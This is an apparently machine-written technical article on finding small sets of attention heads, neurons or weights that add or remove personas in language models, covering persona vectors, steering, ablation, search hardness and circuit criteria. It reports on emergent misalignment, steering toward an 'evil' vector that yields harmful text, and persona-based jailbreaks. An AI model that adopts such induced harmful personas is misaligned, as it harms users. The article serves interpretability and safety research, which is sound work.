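# Finding the smallest set of attention heads, neurons or weights that controls a persona in a language model

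## What a persona feature is and which parts of a model can be edited

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. The text often has a recognisable character, or persona, such as flattering, humorous, malicious or withdrawn, which may appear in answers to unrelated questions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, want to know how few of those parts they must edit to add or remove a persona.

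A persona feature is a measurable disposition in a model's output, such as sycophancy or extraversion, together with the internal signal that goes with it. A signal that rises and falls with flattery is only a correlate if altering it leaves the flattery unchanged. Researchers also can't tell from a flattering answer alone where in the network the flattery arose.

### Prompted, default and fine-tuned personas

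The easiest way to give a model a persona is to ask for one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who wants an email written as if by a burnt-out employee. A system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, can set a persona for a whole conversation. Prompting does not change the weights, so whatever produces the persona was already in the model.

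Without such an instruction, a chat model answers as a helpful assistant. Developers build this default persona in post-training, the stage after the model learns from ordinary text. Models seem to drift from it fairly easily. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran long conversations between three open-weight models and simulated users. Coding and writing requests kept the models near the default, while therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI moved them away from it.

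Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights, so the model shows the persona without being prompted to. Lambert gives answers from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring or poetic. When a user asks where to buy steroids, they all decline to say, each in its own style. Fine-tuning can also produce a persona that nobody intended, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful.

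The comparisons an experimenter can make depend on how the persona was created. If it comes from a prompt, the experimenter runs the same weights on two different inputs and compares the results. With a fine-tuned persona, the experimenter can instead run the same input through the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

### One layer as a sum of parts

Both models that recur in this research are transformers, stacks of near-identical layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

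$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both outputs are themselves sums. Attention consists of $H$ heads that run in parallel:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} o_{\ell,i}\, W^{O}_{\ell,i}$$

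where $o_{\ell,i}$ is the short output vector of head $i$ and $W^{O}_{\ell,i}$ is the slice of a weight matrix that stretches it to the width of the residual stream. The MLP consists of $m$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{\ell,j}\, w_{\ell,j}$$

where $a_{\ell,j}$ is a single number, the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{\ell,j}$ is a fixed vector of output weights. A neuron therefore always pushes the residual stream along the same line, more or less strongly and in either direction, whereas a head can push it in many directions.

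These sums define the components, which are the parts of the network that researchers can edit separately: heads, neurons and single weights. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the number of neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the width of the MLP, and the same rule works here. The architecture figures for Qwen2.5-7B come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), except the widths, which come from *Reviser* (2026). The figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

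| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 3,584 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads per layer | 28 | 32 |
| Attention heads in total | 784 | 1,024 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 18,944 | 14,336 |
| MLP neurons in total | 530,432 | 458,752 |
| Weights per neuron | 10,752 | 12,288 |

The last row follows from the type of MLP that both models use (SwiGLU), in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights and one of output weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, one attention head's query and output matrices alone hold about 0.9 million weights, as many as 85 neurons, so a claim about three heads involves far more weights than a claim about three neurons. The 28 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B share four sets of key and value weights, so editing one head's key weights would affect seven heads, whereas editing its output leaves the other heads in that layer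 unchanged.

### Persona vectors and steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard way of finding the internal signal. The method needs only a trait's name and description as input. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a frontier model then writes five pairs of system prompts and forty questions, twenty for building the vector and twenty for testing it. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence. For sycophancy, Izawa and colleagues pair a prompt that tells the model to flatter the user with one that tells it to build rapport through respect and to disagree where it should.

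The target model then answers each of the twenty questions ten times under each of the ten prompts, which gives 2,000 answers. A judge model discards answers that do not match their prompt, such as a blunt answer under the flattery prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses the same method with its own questions, keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

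For each remaining answer the experimenter averages the residual stream over all the tokens of the answer, which gives one vector $\bar h_\ell(x)$ per answer $x$. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{x\in S^+} \bar h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{x\in S^-} \bar h_\ell(x)$$

with $S^+$ the answers that show the trait and $S^-$ those that do not. Steering adds a multiple of this vector back while the model generates:

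$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Each layer has its own vector, and experimenters usually keep the one that steers best. Lambert reports that a model steered with a vector for evil gives slightly less ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$ and produces extreme and harmful text at $\alpha = 2.5$.

Because the residual stream is a sum, and an average of sums is a sum of averages, the persona vector splits exactly into shares. Write $f(\cdot)$ for the operation "mean over trait answers minus mean over the others", and $h_0$ for the vector with which each token enters the first layer. Then

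$$v_\ell = f(h_0) + \sum_{k<\ell}\Big(\sum_i f(o_{k,i})\,W^O_{k,i} + \sum_j f(a_{k,j})\,w_{k,j}\Big)$$

Researchers can compute the share of every head and neuron below layer $\ell$ without editing the model, which makes a search for components look feasible. But a large share doesn't prove that a component controls the persona. A head may pass on a signal that other heads produced, and a component with a tiny share may trigger components with larger shares in later layers.

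The recipe also fails for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tests it on 53 traits in two open-weight models. The paper calls a trait natural if the model already scores 70 or more for it without steering and gains little from steering, steerable if the score starts lower and rises by at least 10 points, and intractable otherwise. Of 19 general personality and style traits in Qwen3-8B, 16 were steerable and three were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable, seven were natural and four were intractable. The remaining trait, evil, gave no vector because the model did not write evil answers even when prompted to. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b did bring out the trait in the original model, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the persona is missing. Because the model already shows its natural traits, it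 only makes sense to search for components whose editing removes them.

### How a judge model scores the result

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from a second language model that grades the first model's answers. Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, following the method of Chen and colleagues. The judge receives the question, the answer and a definition of the trait, and must reply with a number from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present) or report a refusal. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers among the judge's twenty most likely next tokens, which makes it more fine-grained than a single reply.

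A separate prompt produces a coherence score from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the text is not even valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question and shows no sign of confusion. A wrong or cruel answer can still score 100, but the rubric lists hallucinations among the signs of confusion, so a persona that makes up facts probably scores somewhat lower by definition.

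The second score is necessary because strong steering makes the text incoherent. In one example from Izawa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about recycling under a prompt that asks for humour. Without steering, the answer scores 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. At $\alpha = 1$, the scores are 91.2 and 45.6. At $\alpha = 2.5$, they drop to 55.9 and 0.3, and the answer consists of repeated filler words. This damage may not show up on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was incoherent.

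Three human annotators compared pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on 92.8% of the trait comparisons and 91.7% of the coherence comparisons. Each pair contained one answer scored above 80 and one scored between 10 and 30, so this agreement is evidence that the judge is reliable on large differences, but little evidence that it is reliable on a five-point gap between two edits.

### The Assistant Axis

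Lu and colleagues give the best evidence that personas share structure, without which a search would have to start afresh for each one. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including engineer, jester, ghost and hive, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. A judge sorted the answers by how fully the model took on the role. Averaging the activations then gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, since one role could yield both a full and a partial version.

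Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The role vectors have thousands of entries, but 4 to 19 directions account for 70% of their variation. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions along it. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lie at one end, and evaluators and consultants lie at the other, close to the default persona. The Assistant Axis, a persona vector for being the assistant, is the mean activation of the default persona minus the mean activation of the fully played roles.

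Changing activations along the axis also changes behaviour. When Lu and colleagues kept activations from falling below a set level along it, harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign a character willing to do harm) fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on their capability tests.

Finding a persona direction doesn't show that a few components control the persona, because every head and neuron can add to that direction. The persona directions also explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat, so most of what the residual stream carries is something else. Lu and colleagues had to apply their limit at several layers at once to see a useful effect (eight of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B).

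### The kinds of edit

| Edit | Operation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $o_{\ell,i} \leftarrow 0$ or $a_{\ell,j} \leftarrow 0$ | The component adds nothing |
| Replacing | $o_{\ell,i} \leftarrow o^{*}_{\ell,i}$ | The component adds an average value, or its value from another run or model |
| Adding a vector | $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$ | The signal shifts at one place, in the stream or at a single head |
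| Masking | $\theta \leftarrow \theta \odot M$ | Weights $\theta$ survive where the mask $M$ is 1 and vanish where it is 0 |
| Updating weights | $W \leftarrow W + \Delta W$ | Training alters the weights |

Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average to show what the model loses. Zeroing is cruder because it also removes what a head adds to every text. If that contribution is large, later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, and the persona may disappear only because the model is damaged. Using the average keeps the usual contribution and removes what varies from text to text. Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one from another run or another model, so it can test whether transferring that output also transfers the persona.

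Some edits to activations can be reproduced exactly by editing the weights. Setting a head's slice of the output matrix to zero permanently removes that head's output, and adding a steering vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to the layer's bias. Activations patched in from another run can't be reproduced this way, because their values change with the text.

The size of a weight update is harder to define. A LoRA adapter is a low-rank matrix that fine-tuning adds to frozen weights, and at rank one it is the product of two vectors. A rank-one adapter on an MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-7B has 22,528 numbers but can change all 67.9 million weights in the matrix.

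### Why anyone wants a small set

One reason to look for these components is that a developer who knew which few of them control an unwanted persona left by fine-tuning could edit those instead of training the model again, which could have side effects of its own.

The more immediate worry is that an edit will damage behavior unrelated to the persona. The residual stream also carries facts, grammar and instructions, and Izawa and colleagues suspect that adding a vector there amplifies noise unrelated to the trait. If they are right, an edit closer to where the persona arises should reduce coherence less.

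Researchers can also use a small set to test an explanation. If certain heads produce sycophancy, editing only those heads should change the trait score, while making the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers should not.

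## What "smallest set" means and why it cannot be found by trying every set

Suppose an experimenter edits three heads and the model stops flattering people. Those heads are a removal set, but editing some pair of other heads might have had the same effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that researchers usually claim only that a set of components is sufficient, not that it is the smallest. To show that a set is the smallest, researchers need to define what counts as working and rule out every smaller set.

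### The problem as an optimisation

Let $U$ be all the components the experimenter may edit, $M$ the original model and $M_S$ the model after an edit to the components in $S$. Write $T$ for the mean trait score on a fixed list of test prompts, $Q$ for the mean coherence score and $P$ for the score on a capability benchmark. A minimum removal set solves

$$\min_{S\subseteq U}|S| \quad\text{subject to}\quad T(M_S)\le\tau,\quad Q(M)-Q(M_S)\le\varepsilon_Q,\quad P(M)-P(M_S)\le\varepsilon_P$$

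For an installing set, the first condition becomes $T(M_S)\ge\tau$. The two allowances $\varepsilon_Q$ and $\varepsilon_P$ rule out edits that remove the persona by badly damaging the model. There may be no solution, for instance if every edit strong enough to remove the trait also makes the text incoherent.

Whether a group of heads counts as a removal set depends on where the experimenter puts the threshold. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-3B that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. In each version, they replaced the output of five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the version trained on bad financial advice and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the version trained on bad medical advice. Both groups of five heads are removal sets if the threshold is 25%,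 but only the financial group is if the threshold is 15%.

The smallest set also depends on the kind of edit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image classifiers for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that reproduce its behaviour while the remaining parts hold fixed values. They then let those values vary over a continuous range. On one image dataset, only 46.4% of the circuits found by setting the rest to zero still matched the full network, as did 33.3% of those found by setting the rest to an average.

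Test prompts also matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studies how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 when the sentences contained filler and −0.62 when they mentioned three people. A persona set found on twenty questions could be just as specific to those questions.

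### Counting the size of an edit

The number $|S|$ also depends on the unit, since one head holds as many weights as dozens of neurons. Counting the weights that an edit changes gives a fairer comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a head by zeroing its slice of the output matrix changes 128 × 3,584 = 458,752 weights, while zeroing a neuron's output weights changes 3,584.

| Edit to Qwen2.5-7B | Weights changed | New values supplied | Directions at one token |
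|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off three heads | 1,376,256 | 0 | up to 384 |
| Switch off 700 neurons | 2,508,800 | 0 | up to 700 |
| Rank-one update to one MLP output matrix | up to 67,895,296 | 22,528 | 1 |
| Steering vector at one layer | 3,584 (as a bias) | 3,584 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent directions in which the edit can move the residual stream at a single token. A head's output has 128 entries, so three heads give up to 384 directions, whereas a rank-one update gives only one. Three heads are therefore a smaller edit than a rank-one update by the first count but a far larger one by the last.

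The number of weights changed is the most practical common measure because it applies to any edit that can be written into the weights. For a trained update, this number is misleading on its own because a few supplied values determine all the changes, so the number of supplied values should be reported with it. Outputs copied from another model at run time have no equivalent in the weights, so the natural measure is the number of activations overwritten at each token, which is 128 per head.

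### When either of two components is enough

Suppose a persona depends on just two components, A and B. Each has an "on" output, taken from a model with the persona, and an "off" output, taken from a model without it.

| | Either one produces the persona | The persona needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum removal set | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |
| Minimum installing set | A alone, or B alone | A and B together |
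| Switching off one component | The persona stays | The persona disappears |
| Switching on one component | The persona appears | Nothing happens |

In the left-hand column ("either"), an experimenter who ablates one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters. An experimenter who adds one component at a time would make the same mistake in the right-hand column ("both"). Heimersheim and Nanda use these cases to argue that ablating components tests which are necessary, adding them tests which are sufficient, and neither result implies the other. They expect the "either" pattern from components that work in parallel, such as redundant heads, and the "both" pattern where a later head depends on an earlier one.

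In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) test connections by switching them off and by switching them on, then compare the two lists of connections that matter. A connection that matters only when switched off belongs to a "both" group, and one that matters only when switched on belongs to an "either" group. A connection on both lists is additive, meaning it adds its own share to the total. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme and reports that it takes almost no extra computation. The comparison is reliable only if the two lists are about the same length, because otherwise some additive connections are put in the wrong group.

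### Why removal sets and installing sets overlap

The two-component example follows from a general rule. If the persona is monotone, meaning that switching on more components never weakens it, then every removal set shares at least one component with every installing set.

Every installing set shares at least one member with every removal set. Suppose an installing set $I$ and a removal set $R$ had no member in common. Switching off $R$ would then leave all of $I$ on. Since $I$ alone produces the persona and extra components can't weaken it, the persona would remain, which contradicts the assumption that $R$ is a removal set.

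Conversely, any set that contains at least one member of every installing set is a removal set, because switching it off leaves no installing set intact. The smallest removal set is therefore the smallest set that contains at least one member of every installing set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set. Hadad and colleagues prove this relation for circuits, in both directions. In practice, it gives a lower bound on the size of a removal set. If an experimenter finds five installing sets, no two of which share a member, every removal set has at least five members.

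The rule requires both edits to switch between the same two outputs. It doesn't cover a pair in which one edit removes a persona by zeroing a set of heads and the other installs a persona with a trained weight update.

Real networks also break the assumption. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John and found two heads that make the correct name less likely. If a component suppresses a persona in a similar way, the set that installs the persona and the set that removes it may not overlap. Suppose A produces the persona, N suppresses it and B cancels N. Switching on A alone installs the persona in a clean model, and switching off B alone removes it from a model where all three are on.

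Pushing a persona too far can also weaken it. In an example from Izawa and colleagues, stronger steering made a humorous answer incoherent. Similarly, adding a component that looks harmless may disqualify a working set if it damages the text enough to break the limits on coherence and capability. Real components also compensate for one another, which resembles the "either" case.

### Minimal sets that are not minimum

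A minimal set stops working if any one member is left out. A minimum set has the fewest members of all the working sets. Hadad and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both". The network combines all six parts with this operation, and its output is always $x_2$ because equal terms cancel in pairs. The set $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ gives the same output, and removing any one member makes the output wrong. But removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which gives the correct output by itself. The three-member set would therefore pass a check that removes one member at a time, even though it is three times as large as necessary.

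Even testing a set with every possible group of members dropped does not show that it is the smallest. The set $\{v_2,v_4\}$ works and no smaller part of it does, yet $\{v_1\}$ also works, is smaller, and shares no members with it. This problem remains when the persona is monotone. The first problem, that dropping members one at a time can miss a smaller working set inside the original, disappears. Under monotonicity, a set that fails without one member also fails when others are dropped along with it.

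### The number of candidate sets

The only method that is sure to find a minimum set is to test every set in order of size. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, which gives

$$\binom{784}{3}=\frac{784\times783\times782}{6}\approx 80\text{ million}$$

sets of three heads. At one second per set this takes about two and a half years on one machine, or a day on a thousand. One second is optimistic, however, since twenty test questions per set would mean 1.6 billion answers for the judge model to grade. A search for three heads is thus very expensive but not impossible.

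There are too many larger sets to try them all. Splitting the MLP neurons of each layer into eight blocks adds 224 units to the 784 heads, for a total of 1,008. One search over those units stopped at a set of 17 heads, and there are about $3\times10^{36}$ sets of that size. If monotonicity holds, proving that no smaller set works requires ruling out only the sets of exactly 16, but there are still about $5\times10^{34}$ of them. With single neurons as units, there are about $2.5\times10^{16}$ sets of just three.

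### Ranking, greedy search and learned masks

Researchers use three shortcuts. The first is ranking, which scores each component on its own and keeps those with the highest scores. One backward pass through the network can approximate all the scores at once using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each component would alter the output. The second is greedy search, which changes one component at a time and retests after each change. It can start from nothing and keep adding the most helpful component, or start from the full network and remove components as long as the behaviour remains. The third is a learned mask, which gives every component an adjustable multiplier and trains all the multipliers together, with a penalty on the number of components kept.

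According to Chen and colleagues, when these methods rely on switching components off, as most of them do, all three find the whole of a "both" group. For an "either" group, ranking finds no members, because no single removal has an effect, while greedy search and masks find only some, depending on the search order or the mask's starting values. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by running each method with thirty random seeds on the Mary-and-John task. At 1,000 connections, two runs of the mask method using only removal tests differed, on average, by about 90 more connections than two runs using both kinds of test. The increase was 22 for greedy search and 5 for ranking.

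Greedy search can also miss the minimum when the persona is monotone. Suppose five heads, A to E, install a persona with trait score

$$T=\min(100,\;50a+10b+10c+5d+5e+70de)$$

where each small letter is 1 if that head is on and 0 otherwise, and the persona counts as installed at 70. Greedy search adds A first, for a score of 50. B then raises it to 60 and C to 70, and the search stops at three heads. Leaving out any of them brings the score below 70, so the set is minimal. But D and E together score 80. The search passes over them because each looks nearly useless until the other is on, and ranking picks A, B and C for the same reason.

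Starting from the full network and removing components can still miss the smallest set. If either A alone or B and C together would install the persona, a search that tries to remove A first will remove it and be left with B and C. Hadad and colleagues prove that one such pass ends in a set with no smaller working subset if the behaviour is monotone. Without that condition, even repeated passes can stop at a set that contains a smaller working one.

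Greedy search is attractive because adding three heads one at a time takes 784 + 783 + 782 = 2,349 tests instead of 80 million.

### Hardness results

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that any fast search method works in general. It formalizes several common searches. Finding a removal set corresponds to finding at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the network's output. Finding an installing set corresponds to finding at most $k$ neurons whose activations, copied from a run on one input, produce that run's output on other inputs.

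Both problems are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problems remain hard for networks with few layers, and for the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues examine. For example, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set that exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of neurons.

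The problem is even harder if the set has to work on every possible input. When the inputs are a fixed list, the search for a small sufficient circuit can at least be translated into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. When the set must work on all inputs, the problem belongs to a harder class and can't be translated this way. The statement "these heads remove flattery" is closer to a claim about every input, unless it is limited to a fixed list, as in "these heads remove flattery on our twenty questions."

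Adolfi and colleagues also show that a fast method can find a working set with at least one member known to be essential. The behaviour is present with all the components and absent with none, so if they are removed one by one in any fixed order, at some point removing a single component makes the behaviour disappear. Repeated halving finds that point in about ten tests for 784 heads. The other members of the set may be useless. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that greedy pruning often yields plausible circuits because it solves this easier problem.

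These proofs concern the worst case in plain multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as units. Transformers contain such networks, so the results are relevant to searches for neurons, but trained models might have a structure that makes a particular persona easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. I don't think the theorems show that any given persona is hard to locate, but they do mean that a search method's output shouldn't be treated as a minimum without separate evidence.

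Once a search has found a working set, an experimenter can test every subset of it. A set of 17 heads has only 131,072 subsets. These tests would show whether the set contains a smaller working set, but not whether there is a smaller one that includes heads outside it.

The overlap rule can give a lower bound on the size of a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues collect all the groups of up to three parts whose removal breaks a circuit, then compute the smallest set that shares at least one part with every group. No working circuit can be smaller than this set. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly that size, which proves it was a minimum. Their networks were image classifiers whose circuits had a few dozen parts at most, and they chose a definition of "working" that is monotone by construction. Testing every pair of heads in Qwen2.5-7B would take 306,936 tests and would give the same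 kind of bound if the persona were monotone.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most papers on circuits judge a set by three criteria from Wang and colleagues. Their circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They measure performance by $F$, the average of the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the wrong one. $F(C)$ is the performance when every head outside the circuit $C$ gives only its average output, and $F(M)$ is the performance of the whole model.

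A circuit $C$ is faithful to the whole model $M$ if the difference between their scores, $|F(M)-F(C)|$, is small. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model stay alike under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out". If the model has a second route to the same answer outside the circuit, knocking out the first route will disable the circuit but not the model. Wang and colleagues could not try every $K$, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a greedy search for bad cases found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original performance. The circuit thus failed its hardest test of completeness.

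Minimality means that every member $v$ matters in some situation. For each $v$ there must be a subset $K$ of the other members such that

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original performance.

A set can meet this criterion without being the smallest. If two identical routes can each perform the whole task, the set containing both is minimal by this definition, because each route matters once the other is removed. Either route alone would be a smaller faithful set. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, and it fell short of the whole model by only 0.1. The larger circuit accounts better for everything the model uses, but it is not the smallest set that performs the task.

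For personas, faithfulness is the natural standard for a set that installs the persona, and completeness is the natural standard for a set that removes it. Chen and colleagues give a small example in which the two standards select different members. Four connections, A, B, C and D, feed an output. A and B work only together, while either C or D is enough for its part. The smallest faithful set is A, B and one of C or D. The smallest complete set also has three members, but it cannot replace the faithful set or be replaced by it, because it consists of C, D and only one of A or B.

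### Matched random controls

The trait score may fall after an edit only because any edit of that size would damage the model. The usual check is to make the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen components from the same layers, known as a matched random control, and compare the results. Matching the layers matters because the effects of an edit in an early layer pass through more of the network and may do more harm.

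Haseeb and Tahir compared each of their groups of five heads with ten random groups that had the same number of heads in each layer and contained none of the selected heads.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (mean of ten groups) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

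Replacing random heads did not reduce misalignment in the finance and sports models. In the medical model it reduced misalignment by 5.4 points, compared with 16 for the selected heads, so about a third of the apparent effect was not specific to the selected heads. The 10.6-point difference had a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. General damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop in misalignment, because the number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, from 109 to 115 out of 144 in the medical one.

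Ten random groups are only a modest control, because a group of heads no better than a random draw would still beat all ten about once in eleven tries. The test also used only nine prompts. The random groups matched the selected heads in number and layer, but not in the strength of the edit. Fine-tuning may have barely altered some of the random heads, so replacing their output would change almost nothing. A stricter control would also match how far each replacement moves the residual stream. Even a perfect control would compare the selected heads only with typical groups of the same size, so it could not show that four well-chosen heads would have failed.

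## Finding the attention heads that carry a persona

Izawa and colleagues claim that three of the 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B govern its persona and style, and that three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B do the same. That is less than half a percent of the heads in each model. As evidence, they steered one set of heads and, in a separate experiment, switched off a different set.

### How attention carries a persona from token to token

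At each token, an attention head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far and adds up their values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

Only attention moves information between tokens, so a system prompt can't influence the answer without it. Every prompted persona must therefore depend on some attention heads, though possibly on many. This isn't necessarily true of fine-tuned personas, because altered weights can add the same signal at every token without reading it from an earlier one. Researchers look for the heads that carry a fine-tuned persona by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model.

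In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report two small experiments, which they call preliminary, on how a persona lasts through a conversation. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. In one experiment, they held activations near the default end of the Assistant Axis, but only while the model was writing its answers. On the user's messages, the activations were almost the same as without the limit. So the persona signal doesn't seem to stay on during the user's turns, and something has to restore it when the next answer begins.

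The other experiment tested whether the stored keys and values restore the persona. Beckmann and Butlin left the text of the conversation unchanged but shifted the stored keys and values by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, in layers 32 to 47 and only for the model's own past answers. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. On twelve further questions, with ten answers each, the edit lowered a judge's rating of the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

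This is good evidence that attention carries the persona from one answer to the next, since the model could still read everything the character had written. The edit covered a quarter of the model's 64 layers, so the result isn't evidence that only a few heads do so. The score of 2.1 means that some of the character remained, perhaps through the text or entries that the edit didn't change.

Studies of long role-play suggest the same. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (2026) finds that as a conversation grows, models playing famous characters rely more on their own earlier text and less on what they learned about the character in training. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the system prompt's share of the model's attention shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

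### From a persona word to an answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how a single word in the system prompt affects an answer. They told Llama 3.2 1B to answer as a particular kind of student, such as a good, bad, Asian or white student, and gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The prompts for any two of the sixteen personas differed in one token. Compared with positive words, negative words lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.0027.

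For each of ten pairs of personas, Poonia and Jain picked the questions that the model got right under one persona and wrong under the other. They then copied one component's activations from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured

$$\Delta_r = \big(l^{P}_{\text{correct}} - l^{C}_{\text{correct}}\big) - \big(\bar l^{P} - \bar l^{C}\big)$$

Here $l$ is the raw score of an answer option, $\bar l$ is the mean score over the four options, $P$ is the patched run and $C$ is the incorrect run before patching. With the mean subtracted, a component counts as helpful if it lowers the scores of the wrong options, even if it doesn't raise the score of the right one.

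MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 stood out for every pair of personas. Patching the first MLP layer at the persona word alone had almost the same effect as patching it at every token, but the effect of patching at that word faded quickly in later layers. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so they must act through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer description, which attention heads in the middle layers then pass on.

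Poonia and Jain also found twelve individual heads with a large effect, eight that raised the score of the correct answer and four that lowered it. Several of these heads put more attention on words for race than on other persona words. When they replaced the early MLP activations with those from a persona such as "good student", that attention fell sharply. This is the most direct evidence that the two stages are connected.

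Some of the result follows from the design, however. If two prompts differ in one token, the early layers can differ mainly at that token, so patching there is close to swapping the word itself. The outcome measured is also just which of four answers the model chooses, and a model can choose the same answers while writing in a completely different character. Poonia and Jain ranked the heads by patching them one at a time, and nobody has shown that the top twelve work together as a set. Because four heads had a negative effect, switching on more heads may also weaken the result.

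*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (ICML 2026) describes three stages in how a model adopts a fictional character or requested personality. The model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. The first two stages resemble Poonia and Jain's account fairly closely. The paper attributes drift to a persona signal that is present but too weak to overcome the default assistant. A small adjustment that strengthened this signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved reasoning ability. If this explanation is right, a head could control whether the persona is visible just by strengthening an existing signal, and an experimenter who steers that head might wrongly conclude that it creates the persona.

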